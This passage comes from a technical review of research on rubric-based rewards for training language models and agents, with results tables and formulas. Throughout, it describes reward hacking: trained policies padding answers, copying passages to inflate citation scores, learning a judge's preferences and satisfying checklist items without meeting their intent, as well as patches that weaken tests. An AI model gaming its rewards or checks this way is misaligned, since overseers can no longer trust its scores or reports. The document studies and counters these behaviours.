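The training questions didn't cause the failure. A model trained to imitate sample answers to such questions scored 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the untrained model.

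A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model raised the weighted sum's appropriateness score to 49.3, but its coverage was less than 2 points above the untrained model's. With a weaker penalty, ProRubric did well, scoring 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the weighted sum scored only 27.9 and 27.7.

### Compensation is only part of the cause

In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored every policy trained on a rubric reward below the untrained model on appropriateness. When the training was repeated, the weighted sum reduced appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50, so early stopping would have had to happen well before most of the training was done. With ProRubric, it was still 50.3 at step 50 but ended at 35.3. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, showed the same pattern, scoring 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training with the weighted sum and 45.8 after training with ProRubric.

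Something other than adding up credit must account for most of the loss in appropriateness. With a single group, there is nothing to add up, yet appropriateness was 36.9, almost the same as with several groups. An overall score, which also doesn't involve a sum, gave 36.7. These results count against the researchers' explanation that ProRubric's remaining loss occurs because it still adds up credit across groups, which lets extra material raise the score.

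Omissions from the rubrics are a likely cause of the failure, as Mahmoud and colleagues argued about their own medical policies. Adding one item that required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user raised the weighted sum's appropriateness by 8.2 points, about as much as grouping did. Combining that item with ProRubric gave 43.1, better than either change alone. The researchers don't count the item as part of their method because it covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. It also carried as much weight as an average ProRubric group.

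The experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the arithmetic from the effect of the judging either. The judge reads grouped items together and returns one verdict, instead of scoring each item for a formula to multiply. That verdict may be more sensible than the item verdicts would have been. ProRubric's failure clauses also add requirements that the original rubric lacked, though removing most of them lowered the result by only 2.3 points.

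### Science and writing

DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied the same four general criteria to answers in every subject so that the subjects could be compared. The criteria were whether an answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones.

| Subject | Untrained score | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
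|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, grouping the original items worked about as well as ProRubric. In science, neither grouping them nor giving one overall score recovered more than 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5 on average. Science items often require a derivation, so naming something from the list earned nothing. Adding correct material that no item asked for still raised the reward by 10.8 points. The researchers suggest that judges struggle with several demanding requirements at once. But the science rubrics averaged only 7.5 items, compared with 27 to 32 in the other subjects, so the effect of the subject is hard to separate from that of the rubric.

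Judges also disagreed about whether the science answers had become worse. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared whole answers without a rubric, it chose the policy trained on the weighted sum in 262 of 300 pairs. GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in about 90% of the pairs it decided. The trained answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges seem to have given those qualities different weight.

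The compensation argument has a harder time explaining the results for writing. Summing the items awarded 18.9 points for extra material there, slightly more than in dialogue, yet training made the writing more appropriate. The researchers can't explain this. Evidently, measuring what a reward favors isn't enough to show whether training on it will do harm.

ProRubric also scored lower than the weighted sum on ResearchQA, which rewards breadth by scoring how fully an answer covers a research question (61.1 against 62.9). ProRubric's average over seven benchmarks was still higher, at 46.9 against 45.6.

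### Linking items that depend on each other

Grouping treats every item in a group as equally necessary. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead specify which items depend on which. They call it "false credit propagation" when an item earns credit or a penalty without the condition that would justify it. For example, an answer might earn a point for concluding that low potassium is unlikely to be causing a patient's cramps, even though it never explained that the patient's potassium level was normal.

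Their method, GEAR, has a language model draw a graph of these dependencies for each rubric before training. The judge then scores every item, and GEAR discounts the items whose prerequisites look unmet:

$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{Pa}(i)} \big(\hat{q}_j + (1 - \hat{q}_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's score for item $i$, $\hat{q}_i$ is the adjusted score and $\text{Pa}(i)$ is the set of items that $i$ depends on. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of item $i$'s credit that remains if item $j$ is unmet. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 if item $j$ determines whether item $i$ applies. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

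Suppose the judge gives 0.1 to the explanation of the potassium level and 0.9 to the conclusion. The explanation is a strong prerequisite for the conclusion, so the conclusion's score falls to $0.9 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2)$, or about 0.25. If the prerequisite were weak, the score would fall to about 0.58.

Lv and colleagues trained two small models with each way of combining the items, using the same judge throughout. The scores below are averages over medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

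| Aggregation | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| All-or-nothing dependencies | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Conditions written into the items, then summed | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Random links between items did slightly worse than the plain sum, so the content of the graph matters. More than half of GEAR's gain came from writing the conditions into the items and adding up the scores as before. Much of the problem was therefore the wording of the items rather than the addition.

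These scores come from the benchmarks' own rubrics, so they are closer to measuring coverage than appropriateness. People preferred GEAR's answers to the weighted sum's in 72.9% of the pairs where they picked a winner, but they were judging how well the answers seemed to fit the rubric.

A dependency can also point the wrong way. In one of the examples that Lv and colleagues give the model that draws the graphs, the penalty for recommending a drug unsafe in pregnancy depends on the item "Mentions the patient is pregnant". If the judge applies that item to the answer, an answer that recommends the drug without mentioning the pregnancy escapes the penalty.

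### Strict rules can do worse than a sum

All-or-nothing dependencies did worse than the plain sum for both models. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for two other strict rules, one that vetoes answers for certain failures and one that emphasises the lowest-scoring item. Across three models, both rules averaged about 3 to 5 points below a weighted sum on six benchmarks. Two of those benchmarks compare whole answers, so the sum's advantage wasn't confined to tests scored with rubrics.

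Judge error may explain why strict scoring can do harm. If a judge recognises each of five met items 90% of the time, independently, it will credit all five only 59% of the time. A rule that requires all five would then withhold the reward from 41% of the answers that deserve it, whereas adding up the items would lose only 10% of the points on average. In cases that people had labelled, all-or-nothing dependencies kept 23% of the credit that answers deserved for dependent items, compared with 65% for GEAR. Grouping may avoid some of this loss because the judge gives one verdict on the whole group. ProRubric did about as well with partial credit as without it, so its benefit doesn't seem to depend on strict scoring.

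Some developers use strict rules only for the most important items. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, set the reward to zero if an answer about an image fails any essential item. Their models did better than models rewarded only for the final answer, but the researchers also changed several other parts of the reward.

### One overall score with the list in view

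In the medical experiment, the simplest alternative to adding up the items did as well as ProRubric. The judge saw the original list, with no grouping or rewriting, and gave one overall score. The three runs with this method ended within 0.2 points of each other. With Qwen3-8B it reached 47.6, slightly above ProRubric's 45.8. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results from this kind of scoring, which is called implicit aggregation.

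This favours the holistic side on how to produce the score, at least for single medical answers. It doesn't show that judges can do without a rubric, because none of these policies trained on an overall score from a judge without one. The itemised side can also point to GEAR, which scores every item separately and still improves on simply adding up the scores.

Using an overall score doesn't remove the danger of training against a judge either. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, training against an overall score left the model's appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model's.

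## Can a rubric be corrected while the model trains on it?

Even when developers group or link the items, the policy still trains on the same list throughout. Defenders of rubrics point out that the list can change, as it did when He and colleagues added an item against self-praise. If a model wrote such items during training, developers might not have to spot every trick the policy uses themselves.

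Critics reply that the repair always comes late, because by the time anyone notices a trick, training has already rewarded it. An agent can also satisfy each new item without serving its purpose. In the flight example, the item "does not cancel a booking the customer wants to keep" catches the wrong cancellation, but an agent that never cancels anything also satisfies it.

### New items from comparing answers

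Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, look for missing items by comparing the policy's answers with those of an earlier model. That model is either the one training started from or the policy from the previous step. For each question, the method works as follows:

1. The current policy and the earlier model each write eight answers, which form eight pairs.
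2. The model o3-mini reads each pair together with the existing rubric. It turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new weighted items, with instructions to separate helpful answers from those "gaming the system".
3. After a merging of duplicates, about eight new items remain. GPT-4.1-mini scores the current answers on the old and new items together, and GRPO updates the policy.

In the published algorithm, the new items last for only one training step. Bad items therefore can't accumulate, but o3-mini has to find a recurring trick again each time it appears.

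Rezaei and colleagues justify adding items with an upper limit on how far the rubric can mislead training:

$$\|g_U - g_R\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2\big]} \; \|w_I\|_1$$

Here $g_U$ is the update that the true reward would produce, $g_R$ is the update from the rubric, and $\|w_I\|_1$ is the total weight of the criteria the rubric leaves out. The square root measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to a change in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion lowers the limit, provided it belongs in the true reward and the judge scores it correctly, but adding one that doesn't belong introduces a new error.

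In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, a rubric gives nine points for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. One answer adds that only carbon dioxide does this, which is wrong, because sulphur dioxide does too. They present the remark as a good quality that the rubric overlooks, but an item rewarding it would train the policy to repeat the mistake.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on everyday questions and on expert science and mathematics questions. The GPQA-Diamond column below shows results from the expert training, and the other columns show results from the everyday training.

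| Reward | Held-out rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Overall score, no rubric | 58.8 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 | 34.5 |
| Fixed human-written rubric | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Fixed rubric plus universal requirements | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
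| New items, compared with starting model | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| New items, compared with previous policy | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

The fixed rubric beat the rubric-free judge on every measure, although a different model, o3-mini, gave the overall scores. Adding new items improved the results again on every measure. The largest gain, about 8 points on AlpacaEval, falls to about 3 after correcting for length. The universal requirements, which Rezaei and colleagues took from Viswanathan and colleagues, produced most of that corrected gain without any new items. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is three or four questions out of 198.

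AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare whole answers without the training rubrics, so those gains don't depend on an evaluator that shares the rubrics' omissions. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the first column using only human-written items. Rezaei and colleagues did not track how far the training reward outpaced these scores, so their results can't show whether that gap closed.

In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the judge assesses subjective qualities by listing the differences between two answers and writing weighted items about them, instead of using a stored list. It then scores the first answer against the second on each item, from −2 (worse) to 2 (better), and the weighted average becomes the reward. Programs separately check requirements such as word limits. If the two answers were the wrong cancellation and the question about which booking to keep, the judge could write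 an item about checking for duplicates, even though the airline never listed such an item.

A written guideline specifies what sort of items the judge should write and which failures it should treat as unacceptable. Jia and colleagues refine the guideline before training, partly by searching for edits that improve agreement with human choices on about 2,000 pairs of answers. The guideline then stays fixed during training, though the judge still adapts the items to each pair.

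On RewardBench v2, a test of reward models, the judge reached 90.7% accuracy with rubric items written from the differences between answers, compared with 86.2% for items written from the question alone. The training results are less clear. Policies trained with the system averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 68.4 for a conventional reward model, but this 2.9-point lead falls to 1.0 without JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges writing. The comparison also doesn't include a policy trained on a fixed rubric for each question, and it reports benchmark scores without comparing them with the training reward.

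### A research agent whose rubric changes

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent that searches the web and scientific papers, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. Its rubric scores only the final report, whereas the rubric items in *ARCO* change from step to step.

Before training, a language model searches for information on each question and uses the results to write permanent rubric items. During training, the agent makes eight attempts at a question. GPT-4.1 reads all eight, including their search results, and can add up to five items. Positive items reward useful findings that the rubric doesn't cover, and negative items penalise bad behaviour. GPT-4.1-mini then scores the reports. The procedure discards any added item on which all eight attempts got the same score, and keeps the five added items with the widest spread of scores.

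Shao and colleagues describe two behaviours that negative items can suppress. One is copying retrieved passages word for word to raise the citation score, though they don't report how often this happened. The other is writing irrelevant code, which they measured in a small side experiment. They trained a model without search tools on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, a way of giving language models access to documents, and some attempts contained Python code instead of a survey. When new items penalised the code, it became rarer than in a run with a fixed rubric. But the Qwen model was already known to produce such code, so it had not learned to do this during the training. The fixed rubric was also very weak, with one item that required naming the first paper on the subject.

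In the full setting, changing the rubric raised the average on three benchmarks by up to 2 points over the permanent items alone, and the gap grew as training continued. The whole reinforcement-learning run raised the average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so most of that improvement probably didn't depend on changing the items. The benchmarks' judges mostly differed from the training judge, but they also graded with rubrics, so they could miss faults that no rubric listed.

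The gap between training reward and benchmark scores remained. A run that skipped the initial training on sample answers reached the highest reward but scored much lower on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suspect the model may have learned the preferences of GPT-4.1-mini. Within a single run, reward and benchmark scores usually rose together.

Citation quality also slipped while the rubric was changing. The agent had been earning a separate reward for citations, which Shao and colleagues turned off after step 650 because it slowed training and no longer seemed to help. They later noticed that the citations were getting worse and had to restore the reward by hand for the last 650 of the 4,000 steps.

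Another difficulty is that GPT-4.1 has instructions to leave out criteria that apply equally to all eight attempts, so it may ignore a trick they all share. In the flight example, comparing attempts can reveal the value of asking only while some attempts still ask. Once none do, Rezaei and colleagues' comparison with the starting model could still reveal it, but every attempt would fail the new item and GRPO would have nothing to reinforce.

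### Rewording the items a judge misreads

New items don't help much if the judge credits work that isn't there. *MetaRubric* tested this on 1,000 answers that had each earned credit for a particular item. GPT-5.5 deleted everything in each answer that met the item, and two judges then scored the answers again. GPT-4o-mini kept 82.0% of its original awards, and GPT-5.4-mini kept 69.8%.

The training method first makes credit harder to earn. The judge scores each item on whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it, and only the lowest of the three scores counts. The policy also earns a bonus if a small model can answer factual questions by reading the policy's response.

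The rubric changes in two ways between stages of training. First, groups of items gain weight if the policy fails them more often than average, within limits that keep optional items from outweighing essential ones. Second, a model can propose clearer wording for an item, such as changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The new wording takes effect only if it improves agreement with reference verdicts on 20 other cases and a reviewer finds that the requirement is unchanged.

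A revision can clarify a requirement but can't add one, which partly addresses the critics' worry about new targets. It also means the method can't close a rubric gap, though it can reduce judge error.

On PubMedQA, a medical test with fixed answers, the method beat ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric by 6.0 to 20.4 points across three small models. But the paper also tested other training algorithms that apparently used a fixed rubric, and the lead over the best of these was only 0.2 to 1.8 points, or one to nine questions out of 500. On HealthBench-Hard, the most difficult part of HealthBench, GPT-5.5 graded answers with physicians' criteria:

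| Training of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8 |
| GRPO, fixed original rubric | 10.6 |
| Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO | 13.3 |
| MetaRubric | 13.0 |
| Retraining with MetaRubric's final rubric | 9.0 |

In the last row, a policy that trained on the final, corrected rubric from the start did worse than one that trained on the original. This is some evidence against the idea that the process produces a better rubric. The developers suggest that the benefit comes partly from matching the rubric to the policy's errors as they change. Each score comes from a single run, so the difference could also be due to chance.

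The paper shows the training reward rising while stricter judges' scores fall, but only for policies trained on a fixed rubric. For the corrected rubric, it gives final scores but no curves of reward and judges' scores over training, so it's unclear whether the correction narrowed the gap between the two.

### Hiding items at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, hide part of the rubric at each training step without changing its wording. All 16 attempts at a question are scored on the same random selection of items, so their scores remain comparable. The next step uses a new selection, so a trick that satisfies one item earns nothing when that item is hidden.

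The average effect on an attempt's lead over its group is only to shrink it, and GRPO's scaling removes most of that. What remains is noise. If training hides each item with probability $f$, the variance of the lead is

$$f(1-f) \sum_k w_k^2 \, \delta_k^2$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of item $k$ and $\delta_k$ is how far the attempt's verdict on that item exceeds the group average. Suppose $f$ is 0.5 and an attempt leads by 4 points. If the whole lead comes from one item, the variance is 4. If it comes from four items worth a point each, the variance is 1. Training should therefore learn broad improvements more steadily than tricks aimed at a single item. Yang and colleagues call this an intuition, not an established explanation.

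The argument doesn't apply to a trick that satisfies the whole list. In the flight example, cancelling the wrong booking earns full marks on the original four items, so it also earns full marks on any selection of them.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to separate benchmark questions, with Claude's score as the reference. The overclaim fraction is the share of items that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model, and its last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

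| Questions | Items hidden | Best reference score | Late reference score | Late gap between judges | Late overclaim fraction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 | 38.9 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 | 29.8 |
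| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 |

Hiding rubric items slowed the decline in the reference score but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the items hidden. The advantage lasted when Yang and colleagues extended training to two passes through the data. But the peak scores with and without hidden items were close, especially in medicine, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would gain little from hiding items. A stopping signal such as the self-internalization gap might provide much of the same benefit.

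The medical gains are also hard to tell from chance. With the 4-billion-parameter model, hiding half the items raised the late reference score from 23.2 to 26.2, but a second run with the same settings reached only 23.1. The largest model's gains of 6 to 7 points in science are more convincing. Claude graded with the benchmarks' rubrics, so even these gains show only that the policy met more of the listed items under a stricter reading.

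Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, which make hiding items less effective. If three items repeat one requirement and training hides each with a probability of one half, all three are hidden together only an eighth of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped items with similar wording and hid each group as a unit, which raised the late reference score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain came from the 4-billion-parameter medical model, for which hiding items separately had scored 1.1 points higher in the earlier pair of runs.

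They also tested the method of Tyagi and colleagues, which shifts weight towards items on which the attempts differ most. In medicine, one run of a simplified version gave a late reference score of 27.0, compared with 28.2 for the ordinary rubric, and a higher overclaim fraction. Still, the agent in DR Tulu trained on new items chosen by a similar rule, so it may be worth checking whether the rule also favours items that the agent can exploit.

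### What the corrections cost and who checks them

Rubric Dropout adds no judge calls to training, because the judge scores the whole rubric in one call and the training code ignores some of the verdicts. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much as the training judge, so Yang and colleagues used it only for periodic checks.

Writing new items takes more computation. For each question at every step, Rezaei and colleagues make eight comparison calls, merge duplicates, and generate eight more answers from the earlier model. Shao and colleagues grade each item in a separate call. With 32 questions per step, eight attempts at each, and five items kept per question, they need 1,280 judge calls per step. Jia and colleagues make fewer comparisons by picking one attempt at random from each group and comparing the others with it. A group of 16 attempts then needs 15 comparisons instead of 120,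 but the judge has to write new items for each comparison.

Cost also encourages developers to use one model for several jobs, such as writing the rubric and judging with it. A model that overlooks a fault won't write an item about it, and if the judge has the same weakness, it won't penalise the fault under any other item.

| Method | Writes or revises items | Judges during training | Grades the results |
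|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | o3-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro and public benchmarks |
| Shao and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | Mainly GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 models |
| Jia and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B | Public benchmarks |
| *MetaRubric* | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 and fixed answers |
| Yang and colleagues | None | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

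MetaRubric's checks are the least independent. GPT-5.4-mini scores the answers, proposes the new wording, reviews it and supplies the reference verdicts, though in separate calls. A revision can therefore pass because it makes the model agree more closely with itself, even if the model misreads the item every time.

Shao and colleagues tested how much a stronger writer and judge matter by replacing both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model they had built the agent from. After 1,000 steps, the average benchmark score had risen by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when they used the GPT models. The agent evidently could improve even with a writer and judge that shared its blind spots. The test can't show which faults Qwen3-8B missed, because the benchmark judges mainly checked for what their own rubrics listed.

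## What happens when agents are trained or selected with checklists

An agent changes files, databases and web pages, and a program can often check those changes without using a model as a judge. That should make undeserved credit easier to catch than it is with medical answers, where a judge has only the text. But an agent also takes many actions before it finishes, which gives a faulty checklist more chances to reward the wrong one.

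### Choosing the best of sixteen attempts

A checklist is under the least pressure when it is used only to choose among an agent's attempts, not to train the agent. Picking the best of 16 attempts can favour a trick only if at least one of them already contains it. A trick that occurs once in a thousand attempts will appear in fewer than 2% of such groups, whereas training can make it common.

In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) used checklists to choose between patches for SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs with hidden tests. Two open models each wrote 16 patches for every bug. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then explored the code repository and wrote a checklist of about 20 weighted items, which covered whether a patch edits only what it needs to, does what the bug report asks, avoids cheating such as weakening the tests,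 and looks likely to run properly. GPT-5 read each patch without running it and marked each item yes or no. The patch with the highest weighted average was selected.

The table shows the percentage of bugs that the chosen patch fixed.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Most similar to the other patches | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| Overall score, no repository access | 37.1 | 50.2 |
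| Tests written by Claude | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Similarity to a patch written by Claude | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| Checklist written without repository access | 36.6 | 52.8 |
| Checklist written with repository access | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice, using the hidden tests | 51.4 | 65.6 |

The checklist beat the overall score by 3.5 and 4.0 points, but it contained information from the repository, which the judge giving the overall score never saw. A fairer comparison uses the checklist that Claude wrote from the bug report alone, which did 0.5 points worse than the overall score for one model and 2.6 points better for the other. The uncertainty on a single result is about 2.2 points (Raghavendra et al.), so most of the reliable benefit seems to come from looking at the code before judging.

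The choice of checklist writer mattered far more than the choice of judge. Replacing GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the judge lowered the result on the Qwen3-Coder patches by 1.6 points. When Qwen3-Coder wrote the checklists instead of Claude, the result fell to about 45%, below the overall score without any checklist, even though Qwen3-Coder could explore the repository too.

The checklist scores agreed fairly well with the hidden tests. A randomly chosen patch that passed the tests outscored a randomly chosen failing patch about 89% of the time. This figure mixes patches for different bugs, so it may overstate how well the checklist ranks 16 patches for the same bug. The human developers' fixes averaged only 0.82 out of 1, partly because some items specified the edit location too narrowly. A policy trained on such a checklist would earn points for editing the listed locations, whether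 or not they were the best ones.

Sometimes the checklist caught problems that the tests missed. For example, one patch was meant to fix a crash in the plotting library Matplotlib, which happened because one part of the program expected a component that another part hadn't supplied. The patch returned an empty box whenever the component was missing. It passed every test but scored low on the checklist. Among patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the checklist, GPT-5 classed 54% of the failed items as useful objections and the other 46% as redundant, too specific or otherwise unhelpful. GPT-5 had also marked the patches against the checklist, so this is a weak check on its verdicts.

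### Selecting steps and then imitating them

A developer can also use a rubric to pick each step as the agent works, then train a model to imitate the result. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with a 36-billion-parameter coding agent at ByteDance. They wanted to discourage behaviour that tests can't detect, such as repeating the same tool call or referring to a file that doesn't exist and recovering later.

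In Huang and colleagues' method, a bug-fixing agent proposes several actions at each step. A judge that can see the correct patch scores them on four human-written criteria (following the recommended workflow, gaining information, planning and avoiding errors), and the agent carries out the highest-scoring one. The researchers keep an attempt for training only if its final patch passes the tests. The agent they trained on 500 such attempts fixed more bugs than one trained on attempts selected by tests alone.

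Running every proposed action would use a lot of resources, so the judge normally rates actions before seeing their results. Alternatively, the agent can continue for several steps along each path, and the judge can compare the outcomes. A weak judge can tell longer stretches apart more easily, but keeping a good stretch can also mean keeping bad steps within it. Either way, the rubric is still under little pressure, because the agent imitates one fixed set of attempts.

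*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) builds training examples by running each proposed action in a sandbox and giving it credit for improving the test results, with deductions for redundant work. A rubric-based judge then rewards steps during reinforcement learning. The coding agents improved, but the method changes the training data, the reward and the search for actions at run time, so the overall improvement doesn't show how much the rubric contributed.

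### Training on a checklist for every turn

In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) put a checklist under much more pressure by using it as the reward for reinforcement learning. They began with synthetic dialogues in which an assistant uses tools over several turns, each running from one user message to the assistant's reply. GPT-5 read each dialogue and wrote a checklist for every turn.

Each checklist item has a yes-or-no question, conditions for passing, examples of failure, a weight and a pointer to the evidence in the recording. It can also list other items as prerequisites. In one dialogue, the payment on a van exceeds the user's $500 target. One item, with a weight of 0.2, passes if the agent suggests a way to lower the cost and doesn't go on to write the caption and hashtags. Some items are strict. If the agent fails one of these, the conversation ends because the next recorded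 user message would no longer make sense.

A judge checks the list after every step, and an item pays only at the step where it goes from unmet to met:

$$r_{s,c} = \text{Sat}_c(x_{s+1})\,\big(1 - \text{Sat}_c(x_s)\big) \prod_{c' \in \text{Dep}_c} \text{Sat}_{c'}(x_s)$$

Here $x_s$ is the state of the conversation before step $s$, $\text{Sat}_c$ is 1 if item $c$ is met and 0 if not, and $\text{Dep}_c$ is the set of prerequisites for $c$. Suppose the flight agent earns 0.4 for finding both bookings and 0.6 for asking which one to keep, and the second item depends on the first. The agent earns nothing for looking up the bookings a second time. It also earns nothing for asking before it looks them up, and it can't earn the 0.6 later because the second item is already met.

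The rule requires prerequisites to be met before a step begins. As a side effect, an agent that satisfies an item and its prerequisite in one message gets credit only for the prerequisite. If "asks for confirmation" depends on "states the refund", the agent scores higher by stating the refund in one step and asking for confirmation in the next.

The tools in this experiment were simulated. If the agent's call matched one in the recording, the agent got the recorded reply. Otherwise, a model made up a plausible one. The same 30-billion-parameter model simulated the tools and judged the checklist items. There was no database to check, so the judge had little more evidence than a judge of written answers does.

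The final agent nevertheless did much better on outside benchmarks of tool use.

| Model | τ²-Bench | BFCL, several turns | BFCL, web search | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After initial imitation training | 18.59 | 19.37 | 14.00 | 56.19 |
| More imitation, on the reinforcement-learning data | 18.36 | 26.75 | 13.50 | 55.32 |
| Checklist training | 26.76 | 36.50 | 27.50 | 68.20 |
| The judge itself | 32.03 | 34.25 | 20.50 | 65.24 |

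These scores don't come from the training checklists, so the agent must have learned something besides how to score well with its judge. It scored higher than the judge on three of the four tests. On τ²-Bench, its retail score rose from 18.4 to 36.4, but its airline score rose only from 25.5 to 27.0. Zhang and colleagues did not train an agent on overall scores from the same judge, so the table is evidence that reinforcement learning with a checklist works better than imitation, but not that it works better than reinforcement learning with overall scores.

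### Why did step-level rewards collapse?

The same checklist verdicts can guide training at three levels. Trajectory-level training averages them over the whole conversation and gives every step the same credit. Turn-level training assigns credit separately to each turn, and step-level training to each step.

Step-level rewards produced the fastest improvement at first, followed by turn-level rewards. But both later collapsed, and the collapse was earlier and worse with step-level rewards. Trajectory-level training was slower but kept improving, and Zhang and colleagues used it for the results above.

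They blame noise in the judging and the simulated tools. The way they calculate credit makes this plausible. If the judge wrongly passes an item with a weight of 0.2 in one of four turns, the conversation's reward rises by only 0.05. But in step-level training, the same mistake determines all of a step's credit if that item was the only one the agent could have satisfied at that step. Larger groups of attempts also gave higher rewards in trajectory-level training, as one would expect if averaging reduces noise.

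The data can't confirm this explanation, but the curves are evidence against one kind of reward hacking. If the policy had been getting better at fooling the judge, its checklist score should have risen. Instead, its checklist score on held-out conversations collapsed.

Even with a perfect judge, the policy could still have exploited the way step-level training assigns credit. When the agent finally meets an item, the method also credits every earlier step at which it could have met the item. An agent that makes five useless tool calls and then succeeds gets positive credit for all five. That could gradually fill its conversations with wasted steps and lower the overall score.

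Zhang and colleagues could have separated these explanations by grading the same attempts repeatedly to measure the noise and by tracking a reference score during each run, but they plotted only the checklist reward. The benchmark results cover only the finished trajectory-level agent, so they show that it improved overall but not whether it had been better earlier in training.

### Checks without a judge

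*TRCA* removes the judge from training and is meant to help agents that almost never succeed. Early in training, 96.5% of a small agent's attempts failed, and 85.6% of groups contained no success, so GRPO had nothing to compare in those groups if only the outcome counted. People and GPT-4o judged that 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts still carried a useful signal, but this figure includes actions whose only merit was that they ran without an error.

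Before training, GPT-5.6 Sol writes 15 yes-or-no checks for each environment as rules that a program can apply. Five detect new evidence, five progress on the task and five invalid actions. The program fills in the details of each task, such as which object the agent has to find, and compares the environment before and after every action. An agent in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, might earn credit for spotting an apple and again for picking it up, but not for saying that it has found the apple.

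The step reward combines two parts:

$$r = (1 - \lambda)\, r^{F} + \lambda\, r^{B}$$

The first part, $r^F$, rewards every action that passes a positive check and penalises invalid ones. The second, $r^B$, rewards only checks that the agent hasn't passed before. The weight $\lambda$ is normally 0.8. If a check is worth 0.2 points, passing it for the first time earns 0.2, and passing it again earns 0.04 unless another check flags the action as a useless repeat.

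Rewarding only new progress ($\lambda = 1$) lowered success in ALFWorld from 92.0% to 88.3%, though this setting also removes the penalty for invalid actions. Removing the reward for new progress hurt performance more than removing the other part of the reward.

The table compares success rates for two sizes of agent, averaged over three runs. WebShop is a simulated online shop.

| Training method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
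|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome only | 77.9 | 71.4 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| GraphGPO | 91.7 | 75.5 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| TRCA | 92.0 | 78.4 | 94.5 | 83.8 |

GraphGPO also gives credit to individual steps, but it bases that credit on how the steps relate to successful attempts rather than on a rubric. It achieves most of TRCA's improvement over GRPO, including nearly all of it for the small agent in ALFWorld. The rubric's contribution is clearer in WebShop, where it adds about three points. TRCA also did better than several other methods on questions that required searching, where the 3-billion-parameter agent averaged 45.4% against 43.5% for the best of the others. None of those other methods used a judge that gave each step an overall score.

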